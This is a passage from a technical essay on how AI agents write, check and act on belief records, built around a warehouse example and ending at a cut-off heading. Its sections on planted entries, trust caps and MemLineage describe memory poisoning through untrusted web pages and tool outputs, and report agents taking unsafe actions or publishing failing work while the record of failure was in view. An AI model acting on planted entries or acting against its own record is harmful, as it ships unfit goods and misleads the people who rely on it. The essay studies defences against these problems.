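*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the best-known attempt, which began in 1984. It aimed to give a computer the common sense that people never bother to write down, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. By 1995, a person-century of work had produced a vocabulary of about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written axioms.

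Lenat had put off machine learning and language understanding because both seemed to require common sense. For example, a program needs some knowledge of police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". The plan was to write enough common-sense knowledge by hand that Cyc could then learn the rest, partly by reading.

The team had to abandon two early choices. The first was to give each assertion a numerical certainty, which became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They replaced most of the numbers with defaults and with statements that one assertion is less likely than another. A belief record whose confidence figures come from several writers has the same problem. The second choice was to write assertions that held everywhere. Even "You can usually see people's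 noses" fails in the dark, so they began tagging each assertion with the contexts in which it is true.

According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions at a cost of $200 million, or nearly $7 an assertion, and 2,000 person-years of work. The project never achieved the expected breakthrough in learning.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods that exploit ever cheaper computation end up far ahead of methods that build in what people know. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds, including ideas about space and objects, are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only methods for discovering them. On this view, a hand-made vocabulary of batches, bays and temperatures will leave out distinctions that matter, and a network that learns its own representation will do better.

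The argument is strong against Cyc's kind of knowledge, because nobody needs to write an axiom about insulin spoiling in the heat when a language model has learned this from text. It is weaker against particular facts, such as which bay Batch 13 is in this morning. An agent has to observe these, and if it keeps them only in a learned internal form, people cannot easily query or correct them.

Writing entries also takes people less work now. A language model, which owes its abilities to the kind of method Sutton recommends, can read a worker's message and write the entry. Records of this kind were supposed to make learning possible, and now learned models fill them in. People still choose much of the vocabulary, but their main worry is whether the model got the facts right.

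### From a message to an entry

On Friday morning, after the cooling failure, a worker sends this message: "Moved the insulin to bay C last night. Gauge there said 9, I think." The record contains two batches of insulin. Batch 13 is in the cold store, and Batch 14 is on its way from the supplier. The writer must complete five steps and can make an error at any of them.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
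|---|---|---|
| Extract the statements | The insulin moved to bay C; the gauge there may have read 9 °C | The writer leaves out the reading, or drops "I think" |
| Match them to known things | "The insulin" is Batch 13 | It attaches the move to Batch 14 |
| Date them | True from Thursday night | It uses Friday morning, when the message arrived |
| Compare them with existing entries | "Batch 13 is in the cold store" conflicts with the new location | It misses that entry, so both locations stay active |
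| Add, change or ignore | End the old location on Thursday night and add the new one | It treats the old location as a mistake and withdraws it for all of Thursday |

The last error would remove from the record the hours Batch 13 spent in a store with no cooling, which an inspector would ask about, while the dating error would add hours that never happened.

A sensor signal avoids the ambiguities of language but goes through the same steps. The number 5.0 from device 7 needs a unit, a place and a time. If someone has moved device 7 from the cold store to the office, the writer will record the office's temperature as the cold store's, and the entry will look normal.

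Omissions are particularly hard to notice. *MemDoctor* (2026) simulates omissions to test methods for diagnosing memory errors, using a language model to remove the needed information from stored records while keeping the text fluent. Nothing in such a record shows that anything is missing, so a reviewer needs the original message to find the gap.

### How often language models get it wrong

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured the stages of writing separately. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, whose jobs, health and tastes changed over the years. The conversations contained about 15,000 facts worth storing. After each session, GPT-4o compared what a memory system had stored with what it should have stored. These are the results for five systems:

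| System | Facts stored | Changes recorded correctly | Changes missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 74% | 53% |
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 94% | 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 37% | 67% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 82% | 54% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47% | 52% | 55% |

Chen and colleagues trace most missed changes to the first stage. If a system never stored a user's old job, it had no entry to change when the user got a new one. Systems recorded a change incorrectly less than 2% of the time, but that is not very reassuring, because so few changes reached that stage.

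In a second version, the researchers padded each user's history to about a million tokens with irrelevant conversation. The share of facts that Mem0 stored fell from 43% to 3%. MemOS's share rose to 82%, but MemOS also stored much more that it shouldn't have, and its accuracy score for stored entries fell from 60% to 44%.

The conversations also contained false remarks by the assistant that the user never confirmed. In the shorter version, MemOS kept out 45% of these and Memobase 81%, though Memobase stored little overall. In one example, the assistant mentioned a user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replied about Linda and Joseph, and the system stored Mark. A warehouse agent could record its own guesses as facts in the same way, so an entry's source should show whether a person reported the information or the agent suggested it.

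Systems have become better at writing memories since then. *MemReader* (2026) reports results for small language models trained for this task. On the shorter conversations, the best of them stored 96.6% of the facts, recorded 94.6% of the changes correctly and missed 5.1% of them. The low figures for 2025 therefore reflect particular systems, not a limit on what language models can do. MemOS still gave the most accurate answers, so better writing did not guarantee better answers. In a warehouse with 100 changes a day, a 5% miss rate would leave about five outdated entries daily.

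#### Recognizing the same thing twice

*MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes between facts that were never written, facts that were written wrongly, and entries that were not updated when the facts changed. The third kind of error often arises from how names are written. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gave memory systems a stream of real facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for, and then asked for the current value. In one version, every statement used the full name. In the other, later statements shortened it, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". The table shows the share of 468 questions for which the current fact came first in the search results.

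| How the system matches names | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match against a list | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity of the whole statement | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Approximate spelling match against a list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| The same, applied to the question as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect matching at writing only | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Deployed memories commonly use the second method. The fourth needs only ordinary software and a list of known names, which a warehouse already has in its stock register. With these short forms, it did as well as perfect matching when entries are written. However, the short forms were mechanical and every question used the full name, so a phrase like "the insulin" would be harder to match.

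#### Deciding what to do with the old entry

A writer that has found the old entry can delete it or mark it as ended. Murshed compared two policies that both returned the same current statement first for each of 468 questions. One policy had removed the older versions, and the other returned them further down the list. The language model Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly when the older versions were removed and 32.7% when they were returned. When each statement came with its year, the model answered 98.3% correctly under both policies. A record can therefore keep its history for auditors without confusing the agent if searches either hide ended entries or show their dates.

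Some deployed systems record updates correctly but fail to use them when searching. In a smaller test with 150 facts, Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. The current fact came first 34.7% of the time, and 83.3% when Murshed made the search put valid facts first. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user's count of bird species had risen from 27 to 32. The memory contained both numbers, but the search returned 27.

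Letting a model delete entries can remove facts that should have stayed. For each new statement, the ERASE method shows a language model the five most similar stored facts and has it keep, rewrite or delete each one. With a capable model, the current fact ranked first in search results 95.3% of the time. With Qwen2.5-14B the figure was 85.3%, and the model also deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement had not mentioned. For 13.3% of the facts, the search results no longer contained any version. An operator could have restored the deleted facts if the store never overwrote entries.

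### When expectation outweighs observation

A language model can also ignore an observation it has received. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) found that this was common in agents' failed attempts at ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. In one example, the agent sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still has to find a knife.

They collected 100 of these cases and measured what the model believed at three moments: before the action that led to the observation, after the action but before its result, and after the result. Each time, they added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key is in the box, and read off the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Writing ℓ for such a score, h for the history and q for the question, the measure is

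A = y × ([ℓ(yes | h, q) − ℓ(no | h, q)] − [ℓ(yes | q) − ℓ(no | q)])

where y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The second bracket subtracts any leaning towards yes or no that the question produces without a history. If A is positive, the model leans towards the truth.

A was close to zero before the action and strongly negative after it, because the model had formed a firm but wrong expectation of the result. The observation then contradicted that expectation, but A rose only slightly and stayed negative. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the situation to the history, A became positive and the agents completed more tasks.

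The paper's remedy is to have the agent write down what it expected, compare that with the observation, and only then rewrite its beliefs. This raised a small model's success rate on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 13.7% to 45.3% after the model was trained on examples. The success rate of the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, working in the ReAct style on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, rose from 47.6% to 49.8%. In the paper's formulas, the model already has the new observation when it writes its expectation, so the expectation isn't a real forecast.

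A writer that has just read "Bay C is at 5 °C" in the record might dismiss the worker's "9, I think" as a slip. A designer can reduce this risk by having the writer extract statements from the message before it sees any existing entries, then compare the statements with those entries.

### Checking an entry before storing it

Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate". Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, add a validation step between an agent's reasoning and its memory. Their system, SAVER, looks for faults such as missing assumptions, circular reasoning and overgeneralization, edits only the faulty steps, and repeats the check until it finds no more faults.

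In one of the SAVER paper's examples, an agent correctly names the book series *Animorphs*, but only because a phrase in the question reminds it of one of the books. A check of the final answer would find no error, and the unsupported step could go into memory as if it were established. SAVER had little effect on accuracy. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 43.7% exactly right with SAVER, compared with 43.1% when several copies of the model debated the answer. The main reason to use SAVER is therefore to keep unsupported steps out of memory. Because the agent audits its own reasoning, a misconception that it holds firmly may still get through.

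The writer also has to attach a confidence figure, and one obvious source, the average probability of the words in the answer, can mislead. Cochinescu compared it in a very small model with how often the model gave the same answer when sampled eight more times. Average word probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones 41% of the time, compared with 66% for repeated sampling and 50% for guessing.

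### Planted entries and capped trust

People plant some false entries deliberately. Anyone who controls a web page, a document or a tool's output can include a false statement, and if the component that writes entries treats all text alike, it will store the statement. The statement can then affect a decision weeks later, when its source is no longer visible.

Reliability estimates based on wording, like those in Singh's Nous memory, do not protect against planted facts. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative tone, Nous gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh demonstrated this with made-up statements and did not attack a deployed system, but any estimate based on wording has the same weakness, because whoever writes the text also controls how confident it sounds.

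Singh therefore caps the trust that an entry can have:

r = min(trust in the source, apparent trust of the content)

An entry's source sets the most trust it can get, and its wording can only lower that. So r is low both for a hedged message from a trusted engineer and for a confident statement from an unknown web page.

To test the cap, Singh simulated a memory in which four trusted reports supported a true value, then added up to 50 false reports from a source with a trust of 0.2. The memory ended up with the false value 100% of the time when it kept the latest, most frequent or most confidently worded value, and 0% of the time with the cap.

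The arithmetic explains why the cap works and where it fails. When there are two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the value it states by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.2 this factor is 0.25, so repeating a claim can never make it more likely. At 0.5 the factor is 1, and above that, each repetition makes the claim more likely. If the four trusted reports each have r = 0.9, together they multiply the odds of the true value by 9⁴, or 6,561. Fifty false reports at r = 0.55 multiply the odds of the false value by about 23,000, so the false value wins. This fits Singh's finding that the cap holds against any number of reports up to a source trust of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

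The formula also counts an untrusted report as evidence against whatever it states, because it gives such reports a factor of 0.25. Someone could therefore make the agent doubt a true entry by repeating it through an untrusted channel. A factor of 1 would be safer, because untrusted reports would then have no effect.

A cap also blocks true reports from untrusted sources. When Singh sent correct information through a source with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. If Wednesday's warning about the sensor had come from an unknown email address, a capped record would still have listed the sensor as accurate. A low-trust report that can't change an entry can still be a reason to send someone to look. The simulation also took each source's trust level as given, while a real warehouse would have to decide how much to trust every supplier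 and device.

### Carrying the source mark through every rewriting

The cap works only if each entry keeps its original source label. Suppose a tool that the agent trusts summarizes an unknown web page. If the summary gets the tool's level of trust, a false claim on the page enters the record with high trust. In Singh's simulation, the false value then won 100% of the time again, but 0% of the time when the summary kept the page's low trust level. Software therefore has to preserve the source label through every summary, translation and merger. Singh simulated this but did not build it.

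Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, did build such a system. Each entry has a digital signature that identifies its writer, and a list of parents, which are the entries the writer had in view. Each entry also has a risk level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A new entry c takes the level of its riskiest parent, counting only parents p whose estimated influence w(p, c) is above a threshold τ:

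level(c) = the highest level(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

Suppose an unknown supplier's document states that Batch 13 passed its temperature check, and the agent saves a summary. The summary inherits level 3 from the document. The agent may use it to answer questions about the document's contents, but MemLineage blocks any sensitive action that depends on it. Such actions include sending money and running code in Ouyang and Hou's tests, and would include releasing a shipment in the warehouse.

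Signatures alone would not be enough, because the agent did write the summary, so its signature is genuine. In scripted tests of three kinds of planted entry, signatures stopped only the kind that came from an unrecognized writer, while MemLineage stopped all three. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often real attempts would succeed. In a trial with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex took the unsafe action in 5 of 20 attempts without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage (95% interval up to 16%). The checks take under a millisecond, even for eight retrieved entries.

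The larger problem is that the system refuses legitimate work. For example, an agent may have an untrusted note in view while paying a genuine bill. When Ouyang and Hou tested 13 such cases, the agent completed none of the tasks under a rule that refused every sensitive action with untrusted text in view. They also tried a finer rule that checked each detail of the action, such as the recipient of a payment, and replaced an untrusted value with one from a trusted source where it could. Under that rule, the agent completed nine of the 13 tasks, and every planted value was still blocked.

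MemLineage's protection also depends on how it estimates influence. The simplest setting gives every entry in view a weight of 1. The untrusted mark then survives any number of rewritings, but one untrusted document marks everything the agent writes while that document is in view. A more selective setting has a second language model estimate each parent's influence, but the mark can then be lost. If the estimate is 0.9 for the first rewriting and falls by 30% with each further one, it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 at the fifth. That is the first estimate below a threshold of 0.3, so the entry loses the mark and counts as trusted.

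An entry with no declared parents also counts as trusted by default, a gap much like Tether's missing dependencies. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that depend on such entries, but it also blocked an instruction the user had stored directly. No setting would have stopped Tuesday's shipment of Batch 12, because the faulty sensor was a trusted source.

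## Whether the system acts on what its record says

MemLineage blocks a sensitive action that traces back to an untrusted entry, whatever the language model would have chosen. Most agents have no similar mechanism tying their actions to trusted entries. The warehouse agent could hold the entry "Batch 13 is unfit", with good sources and correct dates, and ship the batch anyway. Reliance means that an action causally depends on an entry, so changing the entry would change the action. Programmers build reliance into one older family of agent designs.

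### Plans that wait for a matching belief

Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, describe the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they tried on a robot called Flakey in the role of an astronaut's assistant. PRS has a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures it is carrying out. Each procedure has an invocation condition, a logical expression about the system's beliefs, goals or both, and becomes available when that condition holds. A new belief can therefore trigger an action by itself. If the robot is fetching a wrench and detects a warning light for one of the space station's jets, the procedure for jet faults becomes available, and the robot can interrupt its errand.

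Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out the wider belief-desire-intention design to which PRS belongs. Desires are the agent's objectives, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed itself to. In their practical version, each plan has a trigger, which is an event, and a precondition, which the agent's beliefs must satisfy. A warehouse plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
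|---|---|
| Trigger | A truck arrives for a batch |
| Precondition | The beliefs include "the batch is in the cold store" and "the batch is fit for use" |
| Steps | Print the label, load the batch, release the truck |

On Tuesday, one cycle of the program would run as follows:

1. The program reads a new event, "a truck has arrived for Batch 12", and finds the plans with that trigger. It looks up the precondition among its beliefs, finds both statements, and lists shipping as an option.
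2. It chooses among its options. If it could also relabel some pallets, it might put the truck first.
3. It adds the chosen plan to its intentions.
4. It carries out one step, printing the label.
5. It collects any events that have occurred in the meantime.
6. It drops goals it has achieved and intentions it can no longer carry out, and starts again.

If the entry "Batch 12 is fit for use" were missing, the first step would never list shipping as an option, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the program. Rao and Georgeff also verified some behaviors of such agents by model checking, in which software checks the states that a formal model of the program can reach.

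The guarantee applies only to the entry, not to the temperature. On Tuesday the entry was present but its support was bad, so this program would also have shipped the batch. This is why Rao and Georgeff speak of beliefs instead of knowledge. Their first example of an assumption that designers leave implicit, and that sometimes fails, is that sensors are accurate.

Timing can also weaken the link between record and action. Suppose the engineers' report had arrived on Tuesday, halfway through loading. The program removes "Batch 12 is fit" from its beliefs, but it checked the precondition several steps ago. Rao and Georgeff let designers choose how firmly an agent holds its intentions. A blindly committed agent rejects any change of belief that conflicts with its commitments, so it would go on loading. A single-minded agent accepts the change and drops any intention it believes it cannot achieve.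 Whether it stops loading still depends on how the programmer described the goal, because the agent can load the truck even if it can no longer be sure of delivering fit medicine. A simple remedy is for the program to check the entry again just before the truck leaves.

Some of this insensitivity is deliberate. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport. The agent that schedules landings keeps its schedule until it believes that every aircraft has landed or that the next one cannot make its assigned time. A change in the wind alters its beliefs but doesn't make it recalculate, because conditions could change again during a long calculation. An agent can therefore act on a belief without changing its next action every time the belief changes.

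The need for speed also limits what the beliefs can contain. General logical reasoning can take an unlimited amount of time, so the practical version stores only simple statements about the present. Its beliefs include no rules, and it cannot record that Batch 13 is in either bay A or bay B without saying which. Someone also has to write the plans.

### When the record is text in a prompt

A language-model agent usually receives its record as part of a prompt, along with instructions, the transcript and tool results. The model calculates its next word from all of this text and its weights. It can produce the word "ship" without first checking the record's entry on whether Batch 12 is fit. The entry may still determine the output, but an old sentence in the transcript, an expectation from training or an earlier mistake in the model's reasoning can outweigh it. In the tests of Tether, for example,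 an agent often published failing objects with a record of the failure in view.

A PRS interpreter guaranteed that the conditions of any plan it picked held, but a belief-desire-intention loop run by a language model does not. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) built a loop in which the model writes its own plans and saves them for later tasks. The software sends the model the agent's intention and beliefs, along with the whole plan library, in one prompt and asks it to pick a matching plan. The model can therefore pick one whose conditions do not hold.

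One part of the design does constrain the agent. The model writes in advance how to tell that a step is complete, preferably in a form such as "the value of final_answer is known", and ordinary software checks whether that value is now among the beliefs. This prevents the agent from declaring success without recording a value, but the check also passes when the value is wrong. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the agent correctly answered five of 53 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, in a single pass, and seven when it could retry after wrong answers. Lawton and colleagues attribute most failures to unreliable web search and poor use of tools, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the agent followed its beliefs.

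### A filter for proposed beliefs

Li and colleagues propose software that controls how incoming messages change an agent's beliefs. Their Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS) stores each belief as a node in a graph, with a strength, an uncertainty, links to evidence, a rating of the source's reliability, and a score for how open the belief is to manipulation. When a message arrives, a language model proposes changes, such as strengthening a belief, adding a new one or merging two. A filter called the "Cognitive Firewall" then accepts each proposal, reduces it, sets it aside for verification or rejects it.

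For a change in a belief's strength, the filter allows at most

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the statement, r measures pressure in the message, such as urgency or unsupported repetition, and η sets the scale. Take η as 1 and suppose a supplier writes, "Everyone has confirmed Batch 13 is fine, ship it now!" With Q = 0.3, u = 0.2 and r = 0.7, the limit is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.07. A signed temperature log with Q = 0.9 and no pressure could move the same belief by 0.72.

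The factor 1 − u, oddly, makes evidence move a belief least when uncertainty is highest. If Batch 13 has just arrived and nobody knows anything about it, u might be 0.9, and the same signed log could then move the belief by only 0.09. A Bayesian agent would instead learn most from good evidence when it knows least.

Much of EB-MAS is still a design. It covers how opinions spread through groups of agents and how one agent might predict another's beliefs. Li and colleagues illustrate its benefits with simulations in which they assumed how beliefs change, so those results follow largely from the assumptions. They also tested a prototype of the filter with real models:

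| Test | No filter | Simpler alternative | EB-MAS filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to 1,013 deceptive requests with images | 67.9% | 3.7% (a language model judges alone) | 8.2% |
| Harmless cases wrongly blocked in that test | 0% | 25.1% | 2.5% |
| Attack tool used in 400 attacks through tools and memory | 6.5% | 0% (a list of trusted tools) | 0% |
| Unsafe changes stored in 240 attacks over four rounds | 30.8% | 10.0% (a list of verified sources) | 0% |

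In the single-step tool test, a plain list of trusted tools did as well as EB-MAS. EB-MAS did better when a false belief built up over several rounds, for example through sources that shared an origin or through small shifts by a trusted source. Removing its checks for shared origins and accumulated change brought the unsafe changes back to 74 of 240, the same as with no filter. These attacks contained the patterns the two checks look for, so other attacks may succeed more often.

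The tests measured which changes and tool choices got past the filter. No test altered a belief in the graph to see whether the agent would behave differently. In the tool test, the filter partly guaranteed that the agent's choices relied on the graph, since it blocked those that lacked trusted support.

### Asking the model, reading its activations, changing the entry

Where software doesn't enforce reliance, a reviewer needs evidence of it.

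| Evidence | In the warehouse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | Ask the agent why it shipped Batch 12 | The answer is new text, which may give a plausible reason that played no part |
| A probe of its activations | Predict "the store is cold" from the network's internal numbers | The network may hold the information without using it |
| An intervention | Change the temperature entry and run the decision again | It covers only the changes someone tries |

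A person can be paid to report honestly, for example with a reward for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model cannot receive money, and that nobody knows whether it would care about it if it could.

The model's written reasoning may also fail to reflect how it made its choice. SAVER, the system by Yuan and colleagues, checks that reasoning for unsupported steps, but this doesn't establish whether the model relies on it. A model could write a flawless argument for a choice it would have made anyway. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing a model's written reasoning had limited effect on its answers.

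A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a fact from some of a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes input. In a well-known case, researchers trained a network on sequences of Othello moves and could then decode the positions of the pieces, although the network had never received a picture of the board. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves also changed. Other studies have decoded information about places and dates from general language models.

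Decoding a fact from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Suppose a small network stores the temperature as x and whether a truck is waiting as y, and ships goods whenever y is 1. A probe can read the temperature perfectly from x, but changing x from 5 to 11 has no effect on what the network does. A language model is especially likely to contain unused information, because its activations reflect the text of the prompt whether or not that text affects the answer. A powerful probe can also compute a fact from pieces of information that the network never combined.

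A failed edit is inconclusive too. If the network stores a second copy of the temperature elsewhere, changing x has no effect even though the network relies on the temperature.

#### What would make a representation a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should track the truth (accuracy), fit with the model's other such representations (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and help determine what the model does (use). Each is a matter of degree. A probe's score most directly measures accuracy, and the use criterion corresponds to reliance.

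*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied these criteria with simple linear probes. The "heads" of the title are attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well, and pushing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects.

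Even a representation that the model uses can mislead someone who reads it. Language models can keep track of what a person believes as well as what is true. If a text says that Anna believes a red cup is blue, a capable model answers "blue" about her belief and "red" about the cup. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* traces this ability to a shared place for the value, such as a color, and a separate mechanism that selects whose view a question concerns. In three models, moving the part of the activations that held a believed value into a question about reality shifted the answer 87 to 95% of the way towards that value. The shared place therefore seems not to record whether its value is a belief or a fact. If a supplier claims that Batch 13 stayed at 5 °C but the log shows 11 °C, a probe that reads "5 °C" might have found only the supplier's claim.

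### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what an agent's activations contained with what the agent did. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At every step, the prompt contained the full map and whether the agent had the key, but nothing about earlier steps. The prompt was in effect a complete and accurate record of the state, so the agent's bad moves came from how it used the information. The main data were 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

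Probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers combined these estimates into a probability q(s) for each possible state s. They then inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each state, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The belief-action gap for a chosen action a is

R = maxₐ′ Σₛ q(s) g(s, a′) − Σₛ q(s) g(s, a)

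where g(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that action a leads to from s. The gap is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the action that its own belief favors.

Suppose the warehouse agent gives the store an 80% chance of being cold. Shipping is worth 10 if the store is cold and −50 if it is too warm, and holding the batch is worth 0. Shipping then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so an agent that ships has a gap of 2. An agent that holds the batch has a gap of 0, even if the store turns out to have been cold. The value of perfect information is a separate measure of how much the agent would gain, on average, by learning the true state before acting. Here it is 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the agent would ship only if the store were cold.

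Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities for actions chosen straight from the prompt and for actions chosen after reasoning:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief (higher means more spread out) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded, in states new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |

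Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its decoded belief while that belief became vaguer, so a sharper picture of the state doesn't explain the improvement. The probes for the second column read the last three tokens before the answer, when the network may have been representing its chosen move more than its position. Probe errors don't explain the gap either, because it fell from 0.514 to 0.288 on the steps where every probe was right.

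The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The study fitted separate values for the two conditions. Values that fit the agent's moves better make those moves look more consistent, so part of the fall may come from the better fit.

#### When the agent settles on a move

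In 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose a move immediately. The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text later stated a choice of move, but the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so a reviewer who relies on the text to tell when the model decided will usually place the decision too late.

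Changes in the model's preferred move seldom came with corrected beliefs. At many of these points, the researchers also asked the model six questions about the current state, such as whether it had the key. The preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases any of the six answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall although it could correctly answer that a wall was there. Three cases are very few, and the question may have led the model to work out something it had not worked out when it chose its move.

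#### Changing the reasoning and the activations

Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. When made to choose, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made in the situation the prompt described. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who hopes to steer an agent with an accurate record. If the warehouse agent starts its reasoning by misremembering that Batch 13 passed its temperature check, a correct entry earlier in the prompt may not stop it from acting on that error.

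Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct often changed its preference. It did so whenever the model had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. These effects are much larger than those in the studies that Yuan and colleagues cite, so the influence of written reasoning probably varies widely with the task and the model.

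Edits to the activations did much less. The researchers chose a place where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Pushing the activations there towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size did. Replacing all the activations for up to the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

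Mendozza and Søgaard's edits worked much better, but the two results need not conflict. Their edits targeted whether a statement is true, while these targeted a choice among four moves at one stage of the reasoning. Neither kind of edit tests whether the agent relies on a fact about the grid. Such a test would change the agent's representation of whether it has the key, then check whether the agent goes back for the key.

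The grid world is also far simpler than a warehouse. The study tested one fairly small model on one map, where moves had predictable results and the prompt described the whole environment. A warehouse agent works with missing data, stale readings and entries that other agents wrote weeks ago. The study shows that a model can have the right information and act against it, but not how often agents do so elsewhere.

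### Changing the record and watching the agent

Researchers can test whether an agent acts on its record by changing the record and observing the agent's behavior, without access to the model's activations. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents rely on what they have stored from earlier tasks. Some of this was raw experience (step-by-step accounts of past successes), and the rest was condensed into short lessons. The researchers removed each kind, emptied it, or replaced it with material from unrelated tasks. They also garbled the lessons and replaced them with meaningless symbols. The study covered four agent designs, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks.

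Removing or replacing raw experience usually lowered performance substantially, while altering the lessons often made almost no difference. The ReasoningBank design stores only lessons, so the agent had no stored raw experience to rely on instead. On web tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons or strings of symbols made little difference.

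A reviewer who had only compared the agent with and without its lessons would have concluded that it used them. Better performance with access to beliefs, as in the household games, is therefore weaker evidence that an agent relies on them than a change in its behavior when the beliefs change.

Larger models were no more sensitive to the lessons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed similar patterns. Zhao and colleagues give three causes for this low sensitivity: many lessons are vague, models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved text, and models can already do some tasks without help. The first cause may be less of a problem for belief records, since "Batch 13 arrived at 11 °C" is far more specific than general advice about how to search a website. The study also judged reliance mostly by success rates, which can stay the same while individual actions change.

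#### A test for the warehouse

The warehouse can run such a test on its own agent. An engineer copies the full input the agent had for one decision, makes a second version with one entry changed, and runs each version 100 times, because a language model's choices vary from run to run. If the agent ships Batch 13 in 94 runs when the entry is "fit" and in 20 when it is "unfit", the entry has an estimated effect of 74 percentage points on how often the agent ships the batch. The 20 shipments also matter because the agent acted against its record in each one.

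The engineer also has to change whatever supports the entry. If the record still contains a reading of 5 °C and the 8 °C rule, an agent that disregards "unfit" may be reasoning well, because both support the old conclusion. The engineer also has to account for any copy of that conclusion in the transcript. If the agent ships only when the copy is present, it is relying on the transcript.

An agent may depend on a reading even if removing it from the record doesn't change the decision. When two thermometers each support the conclusion that the store was cold, removing either reading should leave the decision unchanged, so the engineer has to remove both to see that the agent depends on them. De Kleer's labels would help the engineer find such combinations.

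If an agent never acts against its record in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that the agent acts against its record less than once in 1,000 decisions therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and those trials have to resemble the decisions the agent will face in use.

Interventions can also help choose which memories an agent sees. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that estimates how each candidate memory affects the model's answer and keeps only those that consistently improve it. On a test built from long conversations, the system scored higher than similarity searches and adopted no planted memories. Such a filter needs a way to judge which answers are better, and the warehouse would often have none when a decision is due.

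### Reading, testing or restricting

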